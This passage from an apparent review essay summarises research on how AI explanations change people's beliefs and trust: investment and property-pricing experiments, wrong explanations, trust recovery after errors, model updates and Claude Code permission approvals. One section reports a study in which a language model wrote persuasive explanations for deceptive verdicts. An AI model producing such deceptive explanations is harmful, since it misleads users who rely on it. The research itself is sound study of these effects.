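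If the gains are real, they justify more trust in AlphaZero's ideas about similar positions, because anyone can check those ideas by playing the positions out against another strong program. Most people who learn from a model can't check its ideas this way, and many also learn less. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations considerably improved people's classification of images while they worked with an AI system, but had no notable benefit for their longer-term knowledge.

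### Beliefs that change unevenly

Bauer and colleagues tested how ordinary explanations affect people's beliefs about a task. In their first study, 607 people played an investment game. In each round, they saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to lend 10 units of money. Participants who lent doubled their money if the borrower repaid and were left with nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

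Participants judged 10 borrowers without help, then 20 with an AI system's prediction, and then the first 10 again without help. Half also saw LIME scores showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Participants learned only at the end whether their decisions had been right, so any change in the final round had to come from the AI system's output or from practice.

People who saw explanations significantly changed how they weighed the traits afterwards, but those who saw only predictions did not. According to the explanations, competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, as participants already believed. Participants gave competitiveness more than three times as much weight as before while the explanations were on the screen, and still about two and a half times as much after the explanations were gone. Agreeableness, the trait they had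 relied on most, hardly affected the model's predictions. They gave it less weight while the explanations showed this, but then went back to relying on it as before.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's beliefs and discount what doesn't. This study can't establish that confirmation bias was the cause, because the explanations also differed in how noticeable they were. A long bar next to "competitiveness" is easier to remember than no bar next to "agreeableness".

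The new beliefs made people's decisions worse.

| Correct decisions | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Explanations did most of their harm in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI system predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% of the time for people without explanations. The published percentages imply that nearly all of these borrowers did repay. The system had already taken competitiveness into account when it predicted repayment, so people who marked these borrowers down for it were in effect counting the trait twice. The explanations could therefore do harm even if they described the model accurately. Both groups expected the predictions to be right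 about 71% of the time, so the explanations do not seem to have lowered people's opinion of the system.

The second study tested confirmation bias more directly. Its 153 participants worked in the German property industry and estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had many or few Green voters. Before and after pricing eight apartments, participants estimated how many euros each feature added or subtracted. While pricing the eight, one group worked alone, another saw an AI system's price, and a third saw both that price and SHAP scores, which broke it down into amounts for each feature.

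Bauer and colleagues describe a belief after the task as a mixture of the earlier belief and the explanation:

belief after = a × belief before + (1 − a) × explanation.

Explanations shifted experts' beliefs roughly a quarter of the way towards the SHAP scores, while seeing the price alone had no detectable effect. On average, experts who saw explanations changed their estimates by €299, compared with about €165 in the other two groups.

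Experts' beliefs shifted more when the explanation agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered prices. For every €100 in an explanation, beliefs moved by about €47 if it agreed and about €30 if it contradicted them. When experts were confident in their earlier belief, the figures were about €45 and €15. Bauer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the experts departed from rational updating. People who know a market well have some reason to doubt a model that contradicts them, because the contradiction is evidence that the model is wrong. The pattern is still a problem when confident people are mistaken, because they most need correcting.

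The experts finally priced one apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market, without any help.

| Average price per m² in Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Saw the AI's prices | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Saw prices and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, the price difference between districts with many and few Green voters was about €1,265. Experts who had seen these explanations applied a difference of almost €3,000 in Chemnitz. Each expert priced only one apartment there, so the averages come from small groups and the exact sizes are unreliable. Bauer and colleagues also found no significant difference in how close the groups came to actual prices. The effect came mostly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most, which supports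 the idea that people carried a belief from one market into another.

An explanation that agrees with what a user already thinks should not increase their trust much unless independent evidence supports it, because the model and the user may be making the same mistake. An explanation that contradicts the user is often more useful, because it gives them something specific to check.

### Wrong and deceptive explanations

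Bauer and colleagues' explanations came from working models, but other researchers have deliberately given people wrong explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024) in which people identified birds with an AI system's help. Some of the explanations were correct, while others didn't match the picture. The wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially people who knew little about birds.

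Spitzer and colleagues (2024) extended this to architectural styles, using text explanations. Incorrect explanations again made people less accurate while they worked with the AI system, and also left them worse at classifying buildings without help afterwards. Baer and colleagues point out that such studies measure task accuracy, and that the effects could come from changes in trust or reliance rather than from understanding. This is a good objection to the results with the AI system present, but it is much less convincing for the later test, because people who no longer receive advice can't rely on it too much or too little. Something they had taken in must have changed their own judgment of the buildings.

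Expertise seems to protect users only partly from a model's errors. Someone who knows birds can see when an explanation doesn't fit the picture. The confident experts in Bauer and colleagues' study mostly resisted explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but readily accepted those that agreed with them. If this holds more generally, experts are most vulnerable to errors that fit what people in their profession already believe.

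A language model can also be made to write an explanation for a false answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,192 Americans. Each person rated 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on each one, and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

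Deceptive verdicts strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more when they came with explanations. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so these features are unlikely to account for the difference. Part of it may arise because people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which would leave honest explanations less room to move them.

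At least one published example is also labelled the wrong way round. The researchers list the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and treat an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. They write that every author checked the explanations. One mislabelled item among 28 trivia statements would not overturn the results, but more such errors would make deception look more persuasive than it is.

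People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably protected, and neither were people who trusted AI less. Explanations were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. In one case, the system said a headline about an event supposedly announced by Planned Parenthood was true because the organisation was planning a bus tour. Even if there had been a tour, it would not show that the headline was true, and a careful reader can notice this without looking anything up. But checking the logic won't reveal that a valid argument starts from a false claim, so a reader who finds an explanation convincing still has to check its facts before trusting the system more.

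Participants gave their second rating right after reading the explanation, and learned at the end that some of the AI system's feedback had been deceptive. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can change beliefs in the moment. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm than the study by Spitzer and colleagues, which tested participants unaided after they had seen wrong explanations.

### Learning from a model and learning about it

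These experiments measure what people learn from a model about the task, not what they learn about the model. People can learn either one without the other. For example, someone who learns from a plant-identification app that mint plants have square stems may not know that the app often fails on photographs taken at dusk.

This difference is hard to see in chess because AlphaZero is so strong. The grandmasters' score was the number of times they matched its move, so a player could improve either by learning better chess or by learning to imitate AlphaZero. The players' comments suggest that the two kinds of learning can differ even here. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. The researchers call this overthinking and marked the answers wrong, but these players may have known more about how AlphaZero plays than their scores show.

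Knowing the ideas behind a model's behavior is different from knowing what it will do next. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), people studied a game-playing program using a list of its five highest-rated moves. The list seems to have helped them describe the ideas behind its play, but they became worse at predicting its next move, partly because the list for one turn could mislead them about the next.

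The difference between learning from a model and learning about it matters most when the user's job is to catch the model's errors. Suppose a system gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and a person working alone gets 200 wrong, independently of the system. The person would get about 80 of the system's 100 wrong cases right. If the person then learns to judge cases exactly as the system does, they become more accurate, but they get the same 100 cases wrong and can't catch any of the system's errors. Holstein and Satzger warn that people's mental models should not come to match the AI system's over time, because a team benefits when its members have different strengths.

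How a user's trust should change depends on what they learn. If an independent test confirms something the user learned from a model, the user has a reason to trust the model more on that kind of question, and less need to rely on it there. Learning where the model fails should lower trust in those cases and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Being able to predict the model's behavior is not in itself a reason to trust it more, since a model can be predictably wrong.

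A user who learns a false rule from a model will probably trust the model more, although the error should lower their trust. The model's later answers will look right to them, and they may take this agreement as confirmation. To check whether the rule is true, they would need to answer some questions before seeing the model's answers, then compare both sets of answers with a source that the model has not influenced.

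## Whether understanding and trust last over repeated use

A user who has picked up a false rule from a model may take months to find out, but most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. Everyday use can last far longer. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its tool for handing programming work to an AI agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. An explanation's effect on a user in the first twenty minutes could grow, fade or reverse with longer use.

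### What lasting would mean

Understanding lasts if people can still predict a system's behaviour after a delay, on new cases and without seeing the explanations again. People who had the AuPair lesson passed a modest version of this test, because they were still ahead on the fifth day.

Trust is harder to judge, since it shouldn't simply stay high. An error is evidence that a system is less reliable than it seemed, and how much trust should fall depends on how long a record the user has seen. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, puts the chance that the next answer is right at

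(s + 1) / (n + 2)

after s right answers out of n. After three right answers in a row, the estimate is 4/5, or 80%, and an error on the fourth lowers it to 4/6, or 67%. After 99 right answers, an error lowers it only from 99% to 98%, so a user whose trust collapses at that point is overreacting. An explanation can justify a quicker recovery, but only if it is true and gives a reason to expect fewer errors. It might show, for example, that the fault affects one rare kind of case.

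Updates to an AI system make it harder for users' understanding and trust to last. What a user knows about the old version may be wrong about the new one, so the user also needs a way to notice that their mental model is out of date.

### Trust that grows with use

People tend to think better of a chatbot the more they use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The chatbot started afresh each day for one group, drew on summaries of earlier conversations for another, and drew on a questionnaire for the third. Ratings of its competence rose by about 0.14 points a session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the last, and the rise was much the same in all three groups. Participants also came to find the chatbot more useful and became more inclined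 to take its advice.

The chatbot had no memory, so its ratings can't have risen because it got to know the participants. They may have learned to ask better questions or got used to it. They did not rate its answers as more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first, which gives little support to the idea that the answers were improving. They also had few quick results to judge by, because the advice was about relationships. The researchers tested overreliance only once, after the last session, by checking whether people accepted impossible suggestions for using a household object. The study therefore can't show whether people followed bad advice more often as their opinion of the chatbot rose.

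Trust can also rise gradually within a single sitting. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write a short argumentative essay with help from an OpenAI model. Before each new request to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it and how confident they were of finishing the essay alone. On average, trust rose by 0.111 points a turn and confidence fell by 0.115. The typical participant spent 23 minutes writing, and the average number of turns was just under five, so each rating changed by about half a point in total.

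Individual participants varied widely around these averages. Trust stayed roughly level for 76% of them and rose by two points or more for 16%, most of whom had started with unusually low trust. People who began near the top of the scale had little room to rise. Confidence fell by two points or more for 27%, and these people more often asked the model to edit their text directly. Essays have no single correct answer to check against, so nobody can tell whether the added trust was deserved. The drop in confidence may even have been realistic, if comparison with a fluent model gave people a more accurate view of their own writing.

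*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) varied the quality of the AI's advice. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI system's help. They trusted an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, and their trust in the accurate one rose over the 20 cases, as it should when a system deserves trust. Compared with another kind of explanation, human-like explanations raised trust only in the accurate system. All participants received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how explanations compare with none.

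Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than students who used it less (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5). Because the survey didn't follow students over time, it can't show whether anyone's trust changed. Use may build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT may use it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the rest. One student said he had begun to trust it for finding information, then looked up its references and discovered that some didn't exist.

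### Trust after an error

Studies that run for weeks are rare partly because people drop out. In a seven-week pilot for *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024), only 13 of 75 participants finished. The researchers then cut the study to seven working days and paid everyone who completed it instead of holding a prize draw, and 171 of 205 finished.

Each day, participants studied a text about new technology and took a five-question quiz. An assistant called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to concentrate on. Participants believed that PLANT was a language-processing program, but the researchers wrote its recommendations. On the fourth day, the researchers gave about half of the participants a bad recommendation. Some participants could open a description of how PLANT worked. If they received the bad recommendation, they also got a notice that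 one of PLANT's models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved, and they could click for more details.

Participants rated their trust after every quiz, on a scale up to 100. On the fourth day, trust averaged 74.4 among people who had received the bad recommendation and 86.7 among the others. Explanations made no significant difference to trust on the first day, or over the week for people whose assistant never failed. On the fifth day, when PLANT was working again, trust averaged 84.8 among people given an explanation of the fault and 79.7 among people given none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

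Zafari and colleagues conclude that their results don't support their prediction that recovery would be stronger with explanations. They may be too strict, because they did find a significantly larger rise between the fourth and fifth days in the group with explanations. But the two groups' averages over those two days were almost the same, so the group with explanations must have been lower on the fourth day. Part of its stronger recovery may just reflect that it had fallen further.

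Any extra recovery in trust was also probably not well founded. The notice blamed an algorithm that did not exist, so anyone it reassured was relying on a false explanation, although PLANT did give good recommendations from then on.

The paper's abstract mentions a trend for explanations to make the system seem trustworthy even when people didn't open them. This is based on optional interviews and a focus group, where several participants said they would want explanations to be available even if they never read them. That is a preference rather than a measured rise in trust. Still, people may take the offer of an explanation as a sign of openness, which could raise their trust without improving their understanding of the system.

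A smaller study, *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tracked trust from one answer to the next. Its 68 participants rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong, and trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Laplace's rule gives a curve of a similar shape, because each additional right answer raises the estimate by less as the record grows. But participants' trust recovered much more slowly than their ratings of the answers, and some described lasting distrust.

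The researchers tried to help trust recover faster with confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or user feedback. Trust recovered equally fast with all three. They tested each method on only about 23 people and apparently had no control group, so the explanation may have done nothing, or all three methods may have helped a little. Pareek (2024) notes that better accuracy often fails to restore trust to its earlier level, and that users who know less than the system may not notice the improvement.

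The studies that followed people over time paid much more attention to trust than to understanding.

| Study | People | Length | Followed trust? | Tested understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on AuPair | 62 | Five days | No | Yes, on the first and last days |
| Relationship advice | 992 | Five days | Rated competence and closeness | No |
| PLANT | 171 | Seven days | Yes, daily | No |
| Essay writing | 302 | About 40 minutes | Yes, every turn | No |

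The experiments with prison sentences and trivia questions also report only on trust and reliance. Therefore, none of these studies can show whether trust rose or recovered because people understood the system better.

### First impressions

An early error may do more damage than a late one. Zafari and colleagues cite a robot experiment with this result, but in other robot experiments a failure at the end of the task did the most harm. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) examined how first impressions affect both understanding and reliance.

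In the study, 110 students used a program that searched cooking videos for activities, such as cutting a carrot, to check whether kitchen staff were following rules. One rule, for example, was that employees must not use pineapples on more than three days a week. Four of the rules involved things the program recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Some students started with the rules the program handled well, and others with the rules it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the parts of a video the program had relied on, the activities it had detected there and how confident it was.

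Students who saw the program's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they relied on the program too much. But the students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at. Developers may therefore have to choose between better decisions and a more accurate mental model when they decide what new users see first. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting with strengths while mixing in some errors and explaining them, but they haven't tested this.

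Explanations corrected neither impression, making no significant difference to the number of mistakes or to the students' estimates of the program's accuracy. In a final test, students predicted whether the program would match particular pictures to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who hadn't and 50% expected from guessing.

Explanations made students more confident in these predictions, and the effect was clearest among students who had seen the system's weaknesses first. Without explanations, these students were less confident than those who had seen its strengths first. This lower confidence was appropriate, because everyone did badly on the test. Explanations raised their confidence but did not improve their predictions.

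The experiment took about 20 minutes, so a "first impression" here means the first few rules on a list of nine. Explanations failed to undo an early bias within that one session, but the experiment can't show whether the bias would survive a month of use, when people would see many more of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

### When the model changes

A user with a good mental model of a system can lose the benefit of it when the system is updated. One example is the doctor whose readmission system became more accurate overall but began to fail on elderly patients. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version is right about 950 patients, including all the elderly ones. The new version is right about 980, and its 20 errors are all about elderly patients. If she accepts its answers for elderly patients without checking and catches every error among the rest, her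 own mistakes rise from none to 20, even though the system makes 30 fewer.

Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. An update to an AI system is fully backward compatible if it introduces no new errors. They measure how close an update comes to this with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

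In the example, C is 930/950, or 0.98, which is nearly perfect even though the new errors fall exactly where the doctor has stopped checking. C treats all new errors alike, so Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular user, which allows new errors only on cases where that user doesn't trust the system.

The researchers used a longer version of the assembly-line game with Marvin to test how incompatible updates affect people. Players completed 150 rounds, and after the first 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If Marvin had been failing on blue squares, a compatible update might leave it failing only on small blue squares. An incompatible update introduced errors on objects it used to get right. Players did better after a compatible update. After an incompatible one, they did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new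 pattern of errors. Their results then stabilized, but they had the advantage of being told after every round whether Marvin had been right.

Ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were all better at separating risky cases from safe ones, yet their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can improve the score by changing what they train the new model to minimise:

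L_c = L + λD.

Here L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of D. In simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing more.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied updates that change a system's explanations without changing its answers. They ran three experiments of about 12 minutes each, with 361, 394 and 412 people. Participants judged either whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous or whether 30 borrowers would default, with help from an AI system. For each case, the system gave its answer and highlighted the two features that had influenced it most. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. The new versions all gave identical answers, but some highlighted the features the old version would have chosen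 and others highlighted different ones.

How much the explanations changed had no reliable effect on how often people adopted the system's advice, but it did affect how they felt about the system when they knew something about the subject. In one loan experiment, the old version highlighted features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month in which a borrower opened their first credit account. When the new version highlighted sensible ones, such as credit score, trust rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people whose explanations stayed the same. In the other loan experiment, the old version highlighted sensible features and the new one highlighted irrelevant ones, and trust fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Both results narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who had best understood the old version, trust changed clearly,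 by about half a standard deviation.

The participants were partly right to care, because a model that relies on calendar months may well fail on new borrowers, but they had seen no evidence that it was failing. Among those who understood the old version best, people who noticed a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the new version was more accurate, although nobody had told them whether any answer was right. They seem to have assumed that updates improve a model.

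Most participants did not have an accurate mental model before the update. The researchers chose the first 15 cases to repeat only three patterns, then asked one question about each pattern. Between 27% and 29% of people in each experiment answered all three correctly. Wang and Yin suggest that developers should point out what has changed in the explanations after an update and say why. They did not test this, and a note about changed explanations would not have warned the doctor unless it also identified where the new errors were.

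### What experienced users of AI agents do

Records of real use cover much longer periods than any of these experiments. Anthropic has studied how often people let Claude Code act without asking permission, and how this changes with experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who have had roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

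These figures could describe people who have learned when to leave the agent alone and when to step in, or people who have stopped paying attention to most of what it does. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may use it for different work than a beginner does. Anthropic attributes the growth in autonomy to several causes, including trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Interruptions may also rise because users who have turned off permission requests can no longer refuse a bad action and have to interrupt it instead.

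Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they do get, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to read than a string of commands and determines more of what follows, so people have better reason to examine it. Some rejections will also be matters of taste.

An approval rate of 97% can't show that trust is calibrated, because it doesn't show which requests people refused. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second stops only about one dangerous action. Researchers can tell these users apart only if they know which requests were dangerous.

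In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with automatic checks. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, a long run of harmless requests gives people good reason to expect another one, so their approval is very weak evidence that the current request is safe.

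Users who carefully check one part of an AI system's work don't always check the rest. *CodeReport Global's AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. They may have good reason to trust the agent with some actions, or they may not think of actions as something to check.

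Field data can also mislead when researchers watch only the people who use AI. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, as well as 228 developers on projects where nobody used agents. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Data from the first group alone could have suggested that working with agents made developers complacent. Compared with the second group, the developers who worked with agents wrote much longer descriptions of their changes and tested their code slightly more.
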